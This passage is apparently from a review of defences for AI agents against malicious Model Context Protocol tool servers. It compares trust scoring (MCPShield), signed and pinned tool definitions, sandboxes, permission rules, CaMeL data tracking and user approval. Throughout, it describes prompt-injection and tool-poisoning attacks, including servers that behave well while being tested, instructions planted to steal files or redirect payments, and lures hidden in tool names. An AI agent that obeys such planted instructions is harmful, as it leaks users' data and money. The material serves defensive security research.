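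Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, reviewed six published defences, including MCPShield. They point out that MCPShield's stage-by-stage results attribute decisions already made to individual stages, and that the test was not repeated with any stage removed. The results therefore don't show how much protection a developer would lose by leaving out the review stage, or how much that stage would catch by itself.

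### False alarms

Zhou and colleagues claim in their abstract that MCPShield avoids false positives on harmless servers, but their measurements support this for only some models. Over five runs, the false-positive rate averaged 2.35% with GPT-4o-mini, 3.21% with Gemini 3 Flash and 3.53% with Kimi K2, but 12.06% with MiniMax-M2, 18.82% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 29.41% with Qwen3-235B. The mean across the six models is about 11.6%.

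In defence of these figures, Zhou and colleagues note that MCPShield rejected harmless servers much less often than malicious ones. That shows it can tell the two apart, but a user also needs to know how often a flag is right, and this depends on how common malicious servers are. If a share π of servers is malicious, and the system flags a share d of the malicious ones and a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of flagged servers that are malicious is

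πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If 1% of servers are malicious, or 100 in 10,000, then at the average rates MCPShield flags about 95 of the malicious servers and about 1,145 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about one flagged server in 13 is malicious. For half of the flags to be right, the false-flag rate would have to fall to just under 1%, which no model in the test achieved.

Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that a computer intrusion detector is effective only if its false-alarm rate is very low. Most of what such a detector examines is harmless, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument.

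The 1% is an assumption, and the real figure may be very different. The best counts are of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads and runs on the user's machine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in two public registries, or 0.16%. At that rate, only about one flag in 77 would be correct. Their count may be too low, because they ran only the skills that a first scan had found suspicious and stopped each run after 60 seconds. *SKILLLITE* (2026) relays a report by the technology company Cisco of more than 800 malicious skills in a registry called ClawHub, roughly 20% of the total. At that rate, about two flags in three would be correct.

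Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite a scan by Hasan and colleagues that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 randomly chosen MCP servers. If that were the true rate of malicious servers, about one in three flags would be correct. But Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş acknowledge that 83 servers are too few for a precise estimate. The scan may also have raised false alarms.

The choice of model matters almost as much as the base rate. Averaged over the six suites, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B both had a defence rate of 98.1%, but Qwen3-235B flagged nine times as many harmless servers. If 1% of servers were malicious, about one flag in four would be correct with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with about one in 31 with Qwen3-235B.

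Other scanners face the same trade-off. In a test described in *MalTool* (2026), the malware scanner VirusTotal flagged none of the harmless tools but missed nearly all the malicious ones. A second scanner flagged many real-world tools. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful as a reason to investigate. Liu and colleagues' first scan flagged 4,287 skills, of which only about one in 27 was later confirmed as malicious. They ran all the flagged skills in isolation with fake passwords as bait, which reduced the list to 762. Two researchers then reviewed those by hand. MCPShield, by contrast, rejects a flagged server outright. That would be reasonable when an equivalent server is easy to find, but a serious loss when the user has no alternative.

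Repeated reviews add another source of false alarms. With K = 3, an agent that calls a mail server 20 times a day would trigger almost seven reviews a day. If each review had even a 0.1% independent chance of wrongly rejecting the server, the user would lose a legitimate server about once every five months on average. Zhou and colleagues do not break down their false-flag rates by stage, so the review's actual error rate is unknown.

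### The cost of checking

The system makes 12 mock calls to a server with three tools before the first real call, and a model has to write the arguments and judge every result. Zhou and colleagues found that this stage used about 10 to 100 times as many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, as the server's baseline use. They argue that the extra tokens are spread over the user's later use of the server, and that sharing signatures would spread them over many users.

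That reply works better the longer the user keeps the server. If the baseline is one ordinary call, the mock calls add 1% to 10% to the token use of a server that the agent calls 1,000 times, but for a server it calls five times, they use 2 to 20 times as many tokens as the five calls. Zhou and colleagues also describe the overhead as comparable to a small number of ordinary tool uses, which is hard to reconcile with the upper end of their range.

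The later stages add less overhead. Each review of the record used 29% to 78% of the server's baseline tokens, depending on the model, and MCPShield runs a review only every few calls. The sandbox stage often took about as long as the server's normal work, though with DeepSeek V3.2 in the Rug Pull suite it took about twice as long.

Updates weaken the argument from reuse, because the mock calls test the server as it was when the user connected it, and Kraishan's figures suggest that many servers change afterwards. The host must either repeat the mock calls after every update, with the same overhead each time, or rely on the sandbox and the review to catch whatever the update introduced.

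### Remote servers, marked tests and adaptive attackers

MCPShield's sandbox cannot cover remote servers, and about 36% of the version records in Kraishan's census list a remote address. A host could still make mock calls to these servers and compare visible results over time, as SHIELD, a later defence, does in *TrustShiftProbe* (2026). But it would lose the sandbox, which caught almost half of the servers in the Rug Pull suite and more than a third of those in Adaptive Attack.

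The samples were also small. Each suite contained between 10 and 18 malicious servers, so one server could move a suite's result by 6 to 10 percentage points. Most of the false-flag rates are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that the harmless group had only about 17 servers. Even if MCPShield had flagged none of them, its actual false-flag rate could be as high as about 18%, by the rule of three. Running the same servers five times shows how much a model's verdicts vary, but it doesn't make the sample more representative.

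A more basic weakness of mock calls is that each one carries a marker identifying it as a test, so a malicious server can read the marker and behave well until the real calls begin. One server in the Adaptive Attack suite does this, performing hidden file operations and making outside connections only when a call is not a mock. MCPShield still caught every server in that suite, but it needed the sandbox. Mock calls can also cause problems with honest servers. For example, a mail server that ignored the marker would carry out a mock call to its send tool as a real request.

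Removing the marker would help only partly, because an attacker might recognise invented senders and dates or wait. An attacker who knows that the baseline covers five calls could also introduce harmful behaviour during those calls, or change the server's behaviour gradually, in steps too small to receive a high rating. Zhou and colleagues name robustness against adaptive adversaries as future work, although they have a suite called Adaptive Attack. The 95.30% is therefore best read as a result against known attacks, and it may overstate MCPShield's protection against someone who has studied it.

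No one seems to have independently replicated the MCPShield paper since its release in February 2026. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did not rerun the system, and they warn against ranking it alongside the other defences because each team used its own test data and its own rules for counting errors. They illustrate the effect of counting rules with their own defence, CASCADE. In one configuration, its false-flag rate was 11.70% if referrals to a human counted as flags and 1.51% if only outright denials did.

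Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) also object, in *ChainWatch*, that the published tests of MCPShield cover single calls and single servers, not attacks that combine several calls that look harmless on their own. In one of their examples, an agent with access to a bank account checks the balance, lists the payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. Each step is a normal use of a bank's tools, and the theft is visible only in the sequence and in who the new payee is. They propose running a monitor alongside MCPShield that follows the whole session, but they have only traced the design through five attack scenarios on paper. They have not yet measured how many attacks it would stop or how many honest sessions it would interrupt.

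## The case for verified identity and fixed definitions

Trust scores and mock calls both depend on a tool server's behaviour, which a hostile operator can fake. Those who favour verification want the host to rely on who made a tool and whether it has changed since the user approved it, which are much harder to fake. The host would admit only servers whose maker it can verify, and it would treat a changed tool as a new one that needs its own approval.

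Such checks are also more consistent than a model's judgement. MCPShield's false-flag rate varied widely depending on which model ran it, whereas a digital signature is either valid or invalid, and no wording in a tool definition can change the outcome.

### Pinning an approved definition

The simplest mechanism is pinning. When the user approves a tool with definition d, the host computes and stores a hash h = H(d), a short code that changes if even one character of the definition does. With a modern hash function, there is no known practical way to write a different text with the same hash. Whenever the server returns its list of tools again, the host computes H(d′) for the definition it receives, d′, and keeps the approval only if H(d′) = h.

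The hash has to cover everything the model reads, including the description and the input format. The host should put the fields in a fixed order before hashing, so that a server can reorder them without triggering an alarm. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer allows a server's tool list to vary from one connection to the next, which makes comparison easier.

A flaw in the coding agent Cursor shows the danger of not checking for changes. Cursor reads a configuration file that specifies which command starts each local tool server. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the user's approval to an entry's name and ignored its command. Someone with access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command under the same name. Every time the colleague opened the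 project, Cursor would run the new command without asking.

The flaw, known as MCPoison, has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). Charikov and his colleagues at the security company Check Point demonstrated the attack and reported no victims. They notified Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Since then, Cursor has asked for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space.

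A pinned hash of the approved entry would have revealed the new command before Cursor ran it. If the attacker had changed only the program that the command starts, the hash would not have revealed the change unless it also covered that program. It also would not have helped a user who had approved an entry that was already malicious.

### Signed and versioned definitions

A changed hash does not show who made the change, so an update from the real developer looks the same as a substitution by an intruder. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that developers sign their definitions. Each developer signs with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so anyone can verify the signature but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The signature covers the whole definition, including the version number and the permissions the tool needs.

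The host rejects a definition with an invalid signature. If the signature is valid and the tool is new, the host asks the user to approve it. If the user has already approved the tool, the host compares versions. It asks for approval again if the version is newer. It also asks again if the version number is the same but the hash is different, and logs the change as tampering. If a server offers an older version, which might have a known security hole, the host allows it, warns the user or blocks it, depending on the host's policy.

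A malicious developer can sign a malicious definition, so a signature alone does not make a definition trustworthy. A tool's behavior can also change while its definition stays the same. In an example that Bhatt and colleagues use to motivate their design, a user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper, and weeks later its operator alters the server's code so that it also uploads financial documents. The tool's name, description and version number stay the same, so the definition's hash does too.

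Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's interface contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. The hash would expose a change in the interface, but the wallpaper tool could steal the documents without changing its interface. The design therefore catches changes that appear in the definition and relies on the developer to declare any others. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, but they support their security claims only by reasoning about the design and report no attack tests.

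### Allowlists and trust on first use

A valid signature also doesn't show that the user needs the tool, so a host can keep an allowlist for each server, like the short list of tools that Enclawed permits for Gmail. If the operator later adds a tool, the agent cannot use it until someone puts it on the list. An allowlist of names still needs pinning, because a server could change an approved tool's description without changing its name.

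Pinning requires a first copy to compare later ones with. SSH, a standard way of logging in to remote computers, commonly relies on trust on first use. At the first connection, SSH asks the user to accept the remote computer's key and then stores it. If the computer presents a different key later, SSH warns the user. The method is easy to adopt because nobody has to run a central authority.

The weak point is the first connection. If an impostor answers it, the host stores the impostor's key and will later raise an alarm about the genuine server. With tools, even a server with the right identity may offer a poisoned definition from the start, and if the user approves it, pinning keeps that definition in place.

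### Attested admission, step by step

In Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission, the host's owner decides in advance whose signatures to accept, rather than relying on the first connection. The host then downloads a small signed file, called a clearance assertion, from a fixed address on the server. The file names the server, its publisher and the most sensitive class of data the server is cleared to handle. It may also list the internet hosts for which it is valid.

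The host checks the signature against its root of trust, a list of public keys and the clearance levels each key may certify. The strict version of Enclawed locks this list at startup, so an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot add a key. Each level has a rank, and a server may receive data only if the server's rank is at least as high as the data's. On the default scale, "internal" has rank 1 and "confidential" has rank 2, so a server cleared for internal data cannot receive confidential mail.

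The host refuses the server if any of these checks fails:

- the file has a signature from a key in the root of trust, and that key has not expired;
- the key may vouch for the level that the file claims;
- the signature matches the file's contents;
- the level is high enough for the data;
- the server's address is on the file's list, if it has one.

After admission, the host still checks every requested tool against the server's allowlist before sending data over the network, and it repeats the clearance check at every call. An audit record stores each admission and refusal with a hash of the previous entry, so a later deletion or edit breaks the hash chain. None of this changes MCP's messages, and a host without the extension ignores the file.

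If the owner has chosen the keys well and nobody has stolen one, the strict version of Enclawed guarantees that the agent uses only servers that a chosen signer has vouched for, and only the listed tools. The open version also enforces the tool list, but it only warns when a clearance check fails.

Metere used a language model to generate attacks on the system. The host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that the model invented to get past the list, and all 14,378 forged files. Any correct implementation would have refused them all, because the host requires an exact match for names and the model had no private key. Such tests are useful for finding programming errors, and Metere's found one in an earlier version, which failed to tie a valid file to the server it was issued for.

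In Metere's main example, Enclawed connects to Gmail without checking the clearance file, because Google does not publish one. Enclawed relies instead on its own signed extension, which specifies Google's address and the permitted tools. Metere writes that public servers do not publish these files because no standard for them exists. A host that required one would currently have almost nothing to connect to.

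The clearance file contains no tool definitions, and the allowlist contains only names. An admitted server could therefore rewrite the description of its search tool without failing any check. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor, which would store a baseline for each tool under the server's verified identity. Inspecting the data that passes through permitted tools is also outside the system's scope.

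### Identity rules in MCP itself

MCP's rules mostly cover a different kind of identity. They use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server checks the user's consent and issues a token, which the program presents when it uses the account.

The June 2025 revision classified tool servers as services that accept such tokens. It also required clients to specify which server a token is for, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens, according to Model Context Protocol. The November 2025 revision improved how clients find the right authorization server and let servers request further permissions in steps, according to Model Context Protocol. The identity company Auth0 (2026) adds that this revision requires clients to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server.

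The July 2026 revision tightened the rules again. Model Context Protocol lists three main changes:

- An authorization server should identify itself in its response, and the client must check that identity before exchanging the response for a token.
- A client may not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.
- Clients should describe themselves in a published document instead of registering separately with each authorization server, although the older method still works for now.

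The first change addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker confuses a client about which authorization server it is dealing with. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that these attacks are a greater risk in MCP because one client typically connects to many servers. For now, clients check the server's identity only if the response includes it, but in a future version they will be expected to reject responses without it.

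These rules protect the user's account, but they don't establish whether a server is a suitable tool provider. Metere points out that an attacker can hold a valid web certificate for a domain they own. Under the July revision, a server should also include its name in every result, but that name is self-reported. The identity work planned in the latest Model Context Protocol roadmap would give servers a standard way to recognise agents, rather than the reverse.

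### Attackers with a verified identity

Even a perfect identity check cannot stop an attacker who already operates under an accepted identity. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in a browser for WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets pages offer tools to agents. Browsers group scripts by origin, roughly the site's address, so a shop's own code and an advertiser's script on the same page count as one origin.

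One system issues a credential to every script that registers a tool, and only the holder can replace or remove that tool. This reduced successful attacks on the site's own tools from 20 out of 20 to none. The system can also veto any tool without a verified origin. But an advertiser's script that registers its own tool receives a valid credential on the same terms as the site, so the veto never applies to it.

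Labels based on these checks gave almost no protection against hostile instructions. Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded in 71 of 80 runs with the labels and 69 with no defence. Instructions in returned content succeeded in 38 runs with the labels and 42 with no defence. When Lee and colleagues added a second model that read descriptions and results but could not call tools, successes fell to 0 for descriptions and 2 for returned content. That improvement came from examining content, and it did not hold against an attacker who knew the second model's instructions and could see which attacks worked. This attacker got 15 of 16 description attacks through by moving the lure into the tool's name.

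These experiments used a prototype, and an MCP server has no exact equivalent of an advertiser's script. But a dishonest employee, a thief with the signing key or whoever wrote a compromised software library can also act under a verified publisher's identity. The publisher may also turn hostile, as happened with postmark-mcp, an e-mail server whose update secretly copied users' messages to an outside address.

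A fixed definition has a similar limitation. A mail server can return false or hostile results without changing its definition, so a pinned hash would not detect them. Lee and colleagues explain that their labels cannot detect hostile results either, because the browser assigns the labels before those results exist. The host can also pin the program files of a server on the user's machine, but not those of a remote server.

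### Attribution and revocation

Defenders of verification can reply that identity is useful even if it doesn't predict good conduct. If a mail server copies an invoice to a stranger, a verified identity shows who vouched for the server, and the host's owner can stop accepting that signer's key. The host then rejects every server that depends on the key. Under ETDI, the service that issues a tool's credentials can also revoke them. An operator with a bad record cannot simply return under a new name if that name needs a trusted signature. Verified identity also protects trust scores by preventing an impostor from using an honest server's record.

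This deters operators who have something to lose. Google would lose a lot by stealing a user's mail, whereas someone who set up a publisher account for one theft would lose little. The deterrent also depends on the user discovering the theft. Metere's audit record would show that the host had admitted the mail server, but not that the server had copied the invoice. His system supports expiry dates for keys but leaves online revocation of stolen keys to future work.

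Removing a tool also leaves its earlier results in the model's context. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, a tool returned instructions for a bank transfer, and the browser removed the tool when the agent moved to the next page. The attack still succeeded in 70% of runs, down from 80% with no defence. The success rate fell to zero only when the system also withdrew trust from the text the tool had already returned. A host that revokes a tool therefore needs to track which parts of the conversation came from it.

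## The case for limiting what any tool can do

A trust score can be wrong, and a verified publisher can turn hostile. Those who favour limits assume that any method of judging tools will sometimes fail. The host cannot see what a tool's operator intends, but it can often control what the tool is able to do, so they want the user's safety to depend on that control.

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of design principles for secure systems. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. A program that can read only one folder cannot delete the others, whether its author is careless or malicious.

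Limits also reduce how much evidence a host needs before it relies on a tool. Under the threshold B/(B + L) derived earlier, a mail tool with a benefit of 1 per good call and a possible loss of 10,000 needed about 30,000 clean calls. If the host cuts the possible loss to 100, perhaps by giving the tool access to only one folder of invoices, about 300 clean calls are enough. At 20 calls a day, collecting them takes 15 days instead of four years. The limit also caps the loss if the tool's operator is behaving well only until a good moment to turn hostile.

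### Excess permissions in current hosts

Most agents fall far short of least privilege. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, note that the protocol specifies how programs communicate but does not enforce access control, and that tools often have more authority than they need. In November 2025 they reported that GitHub's official server exposed over 90 tools and that most hosts enabled newly added tools automatically. With those defaults, a user who connected an agent to read bug reports would also have given it any tools the server's developers added later. The defaults may have changed since.

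Local servers typically run with all the permissions of the user's account. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to estimate which permissions 296 popular MCP servers need. About 83% needed to make network connections, 74% to read files and 49% to write them. Only a small minority needed to run system commands, yet a server without limits can run any command that the user can.

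Permissions that look harmless one at a time can also be dangerous together. Errico and colleagues give the example of a product manager who connects an agent to e-mail, a customer support system and the company's data warehouse. A stranger can write instructions in a support ticket, the warehouse holds private data, and e-mail can carry that data out. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta".

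### Sandboxes with declared access

AgentBound, a system by Bühler and colleagues, borrows from Android's permission model. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user narrows each permission to something specific, such as a particular folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that holds only the approved folders and settings, behind a firewall that blocks every address the user hasn't approved.

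Suppose an agent writes documentation for a program, using one server to read the code and another to fetch web pages. An attacker plants instructions in a tool's description, telling the model to empty every file it reads and send the contents to the attacker's site. Even if the model obeys, both steps fail because the first server has read-only access to the code and the second can reach only the approved site.

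Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on their own server, which tried to steal a login key, and on two public collections of malicious or vulnerable servers. Without a sandbox, their server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the full sandbox it could do neither. In the first collection, AgentBound stopped two of four attacks, both by servers that secretly switched to another web address. In the second, which has ten servers, it stopped the attacks from six servers, missed those from three, and stopped some of the attacks combined in the tenth.

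The attacks that got through used only actions the sandbox permitted. One server offered to tell the time, but its description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different server. The redirected transfer used only permitted connections, so the sandbox did not block it. *Operationalizing CaMeL (2025)* similarly notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing e-mail, hostile text can still cause an agent to send private data in a plausible message.

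The sandbox slowed servers very little, adding a few hundred milliseconds at startup and less than a millisecond to common operations such as reading a file. Writing accurate manifests is harder. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests automatically, sent 96 to the servers' developers, and report that 80.9% were correct. But 74% of the requests got no response, and the published shares imply that the 80.9% is based on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. In a separate check of 48 servers, the generated manifest exactly matched a handwritten one in 28 cases. Most of the differences were missing permissions, which would stop a legitimate server from performing some of its functions.

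### A sandbox for each operation

One set of rules for a whole server is often too coarse. A coding tool should usually leave the user's system settings alone, but sometimes the user asks it to change them. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a project at Brown University, therefore lets the rules vary from call to call.

The method starts with a program that reads the tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing a file or contacting a website. The program considers every path the code could take, so it can find effects that the tool's description omits. But it cannot determine in advance which file a call will write to, so the tool's developer wraps each operation in a small sandbox that accepts new rules with every call. The program then checks that every operation is wrapped and that the developer's code passes the rules to the sandbox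 unchanged. At each call, the host compares the tool's effects with the user's policy, then either refuses the call or sends it with the rules attached.

Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded coding sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one harmful version, a file-writing tool also sent usage data to an outside address. In another, the agent was about to publish a secret key along with the user's code. A conventional sandbox around the whole server stopped only one of the three harmful versions and blocked one of the harmless ones. Code analysis alone stopped all three harmful versions but also blocked a harmless one. Together, the two methods stopped every harmful version and allowed every harmless one.

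Six cases chosen by the system's designers show that the method can work, but they don't provide an error rate. The test also supplied a correct policy for every call, which a real host would have to get from the user or another model. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, but 93.3% of MCP servers are written in JavaScript or Python, according to a count cited by Bühler and colleagues. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in those languages because code written in them is harder to analyse.

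### Fewer tools and shorter permissions

The host can restrict the agent as well as the server. If an agent only has to find an invoice, the host can give it the search tool and withhold send and delete, much as Enclawed does with its allowlist for Gmail. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents (2026)* states the general rule that an agent's effective permissions must not exceed the overlap between what the agent has been granted and what the tool has declared. If the user lets the agent read and send mail but the search tool declares only reading, the agent can only read mail when it uses that tool.

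Withholding some tools doesn't prevent misuse of the ones that remain. The agent needs the send tool to forward the invoice, and hostile text could supply a different recipient. A rule that permits only recipients the user has named is easy to apply here but hard to apply to a request such as "reply to everyone who is waiting for an answer". Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in exchange for better protection against hostile instructions.

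Permissions can also expire. If a mail server holds a permanent password, a thief who steals it can read the mailbox for months. A credential that allows only reading and expires after ten minutes is much less useful to steal. But a hostile server operator can misuse it immediately, and ten minutes may be long enough to copy the whole mailbox. Limiting what a credential can open, for example to a single message, therefore matters at least as much as limiting how long it lasts.

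Approvals can also be limited. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes a design in which each approval expires and applies to only one caller and one exact request. The host marks the approval as used before the action begins, so an attacker cannot reuse it. If the user withdraws the underlying permission after approving the request, the action fails.

### A benchmark of permission rules

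Liu tested whether such rules still work when an attacker controls the agent's requests. A script made 18 forbidden requests and attempted 25 legitimate workflows under several sets of controls. With no checks on execution, all 18 forbidden requests succeeded. With a set of common controls, including ownership checks and approval prompts that the operator always accepted, 11 succeeded. When the operator refused every high-risk prompt, three succeeded, but completed workflows fell from 24 to 14.

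Two systems that enforced Liu's full set of eight rules blocked all 18 attacks and completed all 25 workflows. Liu built both systems and designed the cases around the rules, so this result confirms that the rules work as intended but is little evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar attacks. Removing individual checks gives a better idea of their value. Six attacks succeeded without the check that every request matches a permission, and one succeeded without the single-use rule.

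The benchmark assumes that the host, the user identities it supplies and the approval channel can be trusted. It also assumes that adapters, the code that connects tools to the system, truthfully declare what a tool does and which file or account a request will affect. A malicious adapter running inside the system could bypass the checks. These assumptions exclude much of the problem with third-party tools, because a hostile developer could also lie about what a tool does.

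Liu also tested the rules with live models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated e-mail, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hostile text planted in the data. DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out four of the attackers' goals when it ran without controls. When controls were in place, the two systems blocked all ten calls that DeepSeek made toward such goals, and GPT-6.1 Sol never attempted any.

In a follow-up with three other models, none pursued an attacker's goal even without controls, so there was no successful attack to prevent. On tasks without hostile text, the controls reduced task success from 68 of 69 sessions to 60 of 68 under one system and 59 of 67 under the other. Both systems took their permissions from the benchmark's own solutions and refused calls that departed from those permissions. A real host has no such solutions, so it would need looser rules or would risk refusing more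 legitimate work.

### Tracking where data may go

Checks on individual calls miss one important kind of leak. A user may allow an agent to read a confidential note and to post to a certain web address, and neither permission forbids posting the note there. Liu ran this case on real MCP servers, using scripted calls:

| Control | Write to a forbidden file | Confidential note sent to a permitted address | Unrelated note sent after a confidential read |
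|---|---|---|---|
| None | succeeded | leaked | allowed |
| Permission check on each call | blocked | leaked | allowed |
| No outside sends after a confidential read | blocked | blocked | refused |
| Sealed content | blocked | blocked | allowed |

With sealed content, the agent receives a reference to the note instead of its text, and the host checks where the note may go. Sealing gave the best results, but it cannot protect a secret that the agent already knows from another source. All the controls failed when the confidential file had no label or the wrong one.

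CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends such tracking to every value an agent handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses two language models and an interpreter. When the user asks the agent to forward the accountant's invoice, a privileged model writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the invoice and sends it to the colleague. This model does not read the mail. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the information the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the host's policies.

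A command hidden in the accountant's message cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never sees the message. It can still corrupt a value, for example by making the quarantined model return a thief's account number when the user has asked the agent to pay the invoice. A policy can prevent this by forbidding payments to account numbers that came from an e-mail. Another can stop the agent from sending private content to any tool whose operator is not permitted to read it.

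### The cost in lost tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. Without policies, the models completed 32 and 34 of 48 runs. With policies, each completed 18. None of the 588 attacks in the runs that finished with policies succeeded, but only 5 of 622 had succeeded without them. In this test, the policies prevented less than 1% of attacks and reduced completed runs by almost half. However, AgentDojo's attacks predate CaMeL, and an attacker who set out to corrupt values might succeed more often without policies.

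Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on untrusted information. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from the file, which a strict policy forbids. CaMeL is not the only system that loses tasks. Garby and colleagues cite a test of TypeGuard on messaging tasks, where policies cut the number completed from 15 of 21 to 8.

The Randori system lets the planning model mark certain uses of untrusted data as acceptable before it sees that data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs without attacks. These exceptions let the agent complete useful tasks that would otherwise be blocked, but a model that grants them too freely would remove much of the protection.

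CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models without data policies, so their results reflect only the separation between planning and reading. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models may also need CaMeL less. In a separate security test, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even when it ran without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that attackers who adapt have had some success against every frontier model tested.

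An attack can also pass from one agent to another when each is running CaMeL. In one experiment, a coordinating agent fetched job applications from a database and asked a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in that request. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Across the security test, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it on each agent. None succeeded when the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels.

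Garby and colleagues found leaks within a single agent too. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it under a condition that depends on a secret. If the condition makes the program skip the change, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. A program could use this to disclose whether an account balance is above a certain amount. To address these leaks, they designed a new programming language and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking rules are sound.

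If CaMeL refuses the last step of a program, the earlier steps have already happened. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, addresses this by checking the possible paths through the program before it runs and returning any violation to the planning model for repair. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs, and CaMeL still has to check facts that are known only once the program is running.

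### False data and remote servers

Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs of Randori. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as directed by a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent needed permission to read the file and to pay, and it used those permissions as the user had asked. Likewise, a mail search tool can stay within its permissions and still wrongly report that the accountant sent nothing. To catch such an error, the agent or the user has to judge whether the result is correct.

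As with MCPShield, the user cannot sandbox a remote server. The host can still decide which tools to show the model, which credentials to give the server and what data leaves the user's machine. But a remote mail server that receives an invoice to deliver can keep a copy, and CaMeL's labels no longer apply once the invoice reaches the server's code.

Adam and colleagues suggest remote attestation, in which hardware on the server proves that the server is running the code they analysed. Their prototype does not include this step. It would also work only with operators who agreed to support it, and an operator who wanted to copy customers' invoices would have good reason to refuse.

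## The case for human approval and the evidence on it

A permission rule can stop an agent from sending mail to strangers, but it can't determine whether the user wants a particular invoice to go to a particular colleague. Those who favour human approval conclude that the user should decide, because the user knows what they want and bears the loss if the agent gets it wrong. Usually this means approving a tool before its first use and then each call that matters.

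Human approval also compensates for weaknesses in the other approaches. A person can refuse the first harmful call, while a trust score drops only after something has gone wrong. A model might obey a command hidden in an e-mail, but a person who sees the command will read it as a strange sentence.

Human approval can be worthwhile even if users miss most harmful calls. Suppose a call is harmful with probability p, a harmful call would cost the user L, the user notices the harm with probability q, and answering the prompt takes time worth k. Asking is worthwhile when pqL is greater than k. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, the loss is $10,000, and answering takes 10 cents' worth of time, asking is worthwhile as long as the user notices more than one in 100 harmful calls. With the same p and k, asking about a search whose failure would cost $1 would not be worthwhile even if the user noticed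 every failure.

But the user can judge only what the approval prompt shows, which is at most the tool's definition and the arguments the model wrote. The user can't tell from these whether the server will also send a copy of an approved message to a stranger.

### Consent in the MCP specification

According to the overview of the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and before exposing user data to a server. This wording appears in both the November 2025 revision and a June 2026 draft of the next one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes in the July revision, lists no changes to the consent rules.

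The requirement is weaker than it sounds. According to the overview, words such as "must" have their strict technical meaning only in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. The page on tools uses the capitalized but milder "SHOULD", which allows exceptions. Under that wording, a person should always be able to refuse a call, and hosts should show the arguments before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Each developer can choose the form of the interaction. The rule on annotations is stricter, and hosts must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host therefore shouldn't skip a prompt just because an unknown server labels its tool as read-only.

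According to its specification, the Model Context Protocol cannot enforce its security principles, including user consent, "at the protocol level". A host that never asks for the user's approval can exchange the same messages with a server as a host that always asks. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, add that the protocol has no way to limit consent to particular arguments or to withdraw it later.

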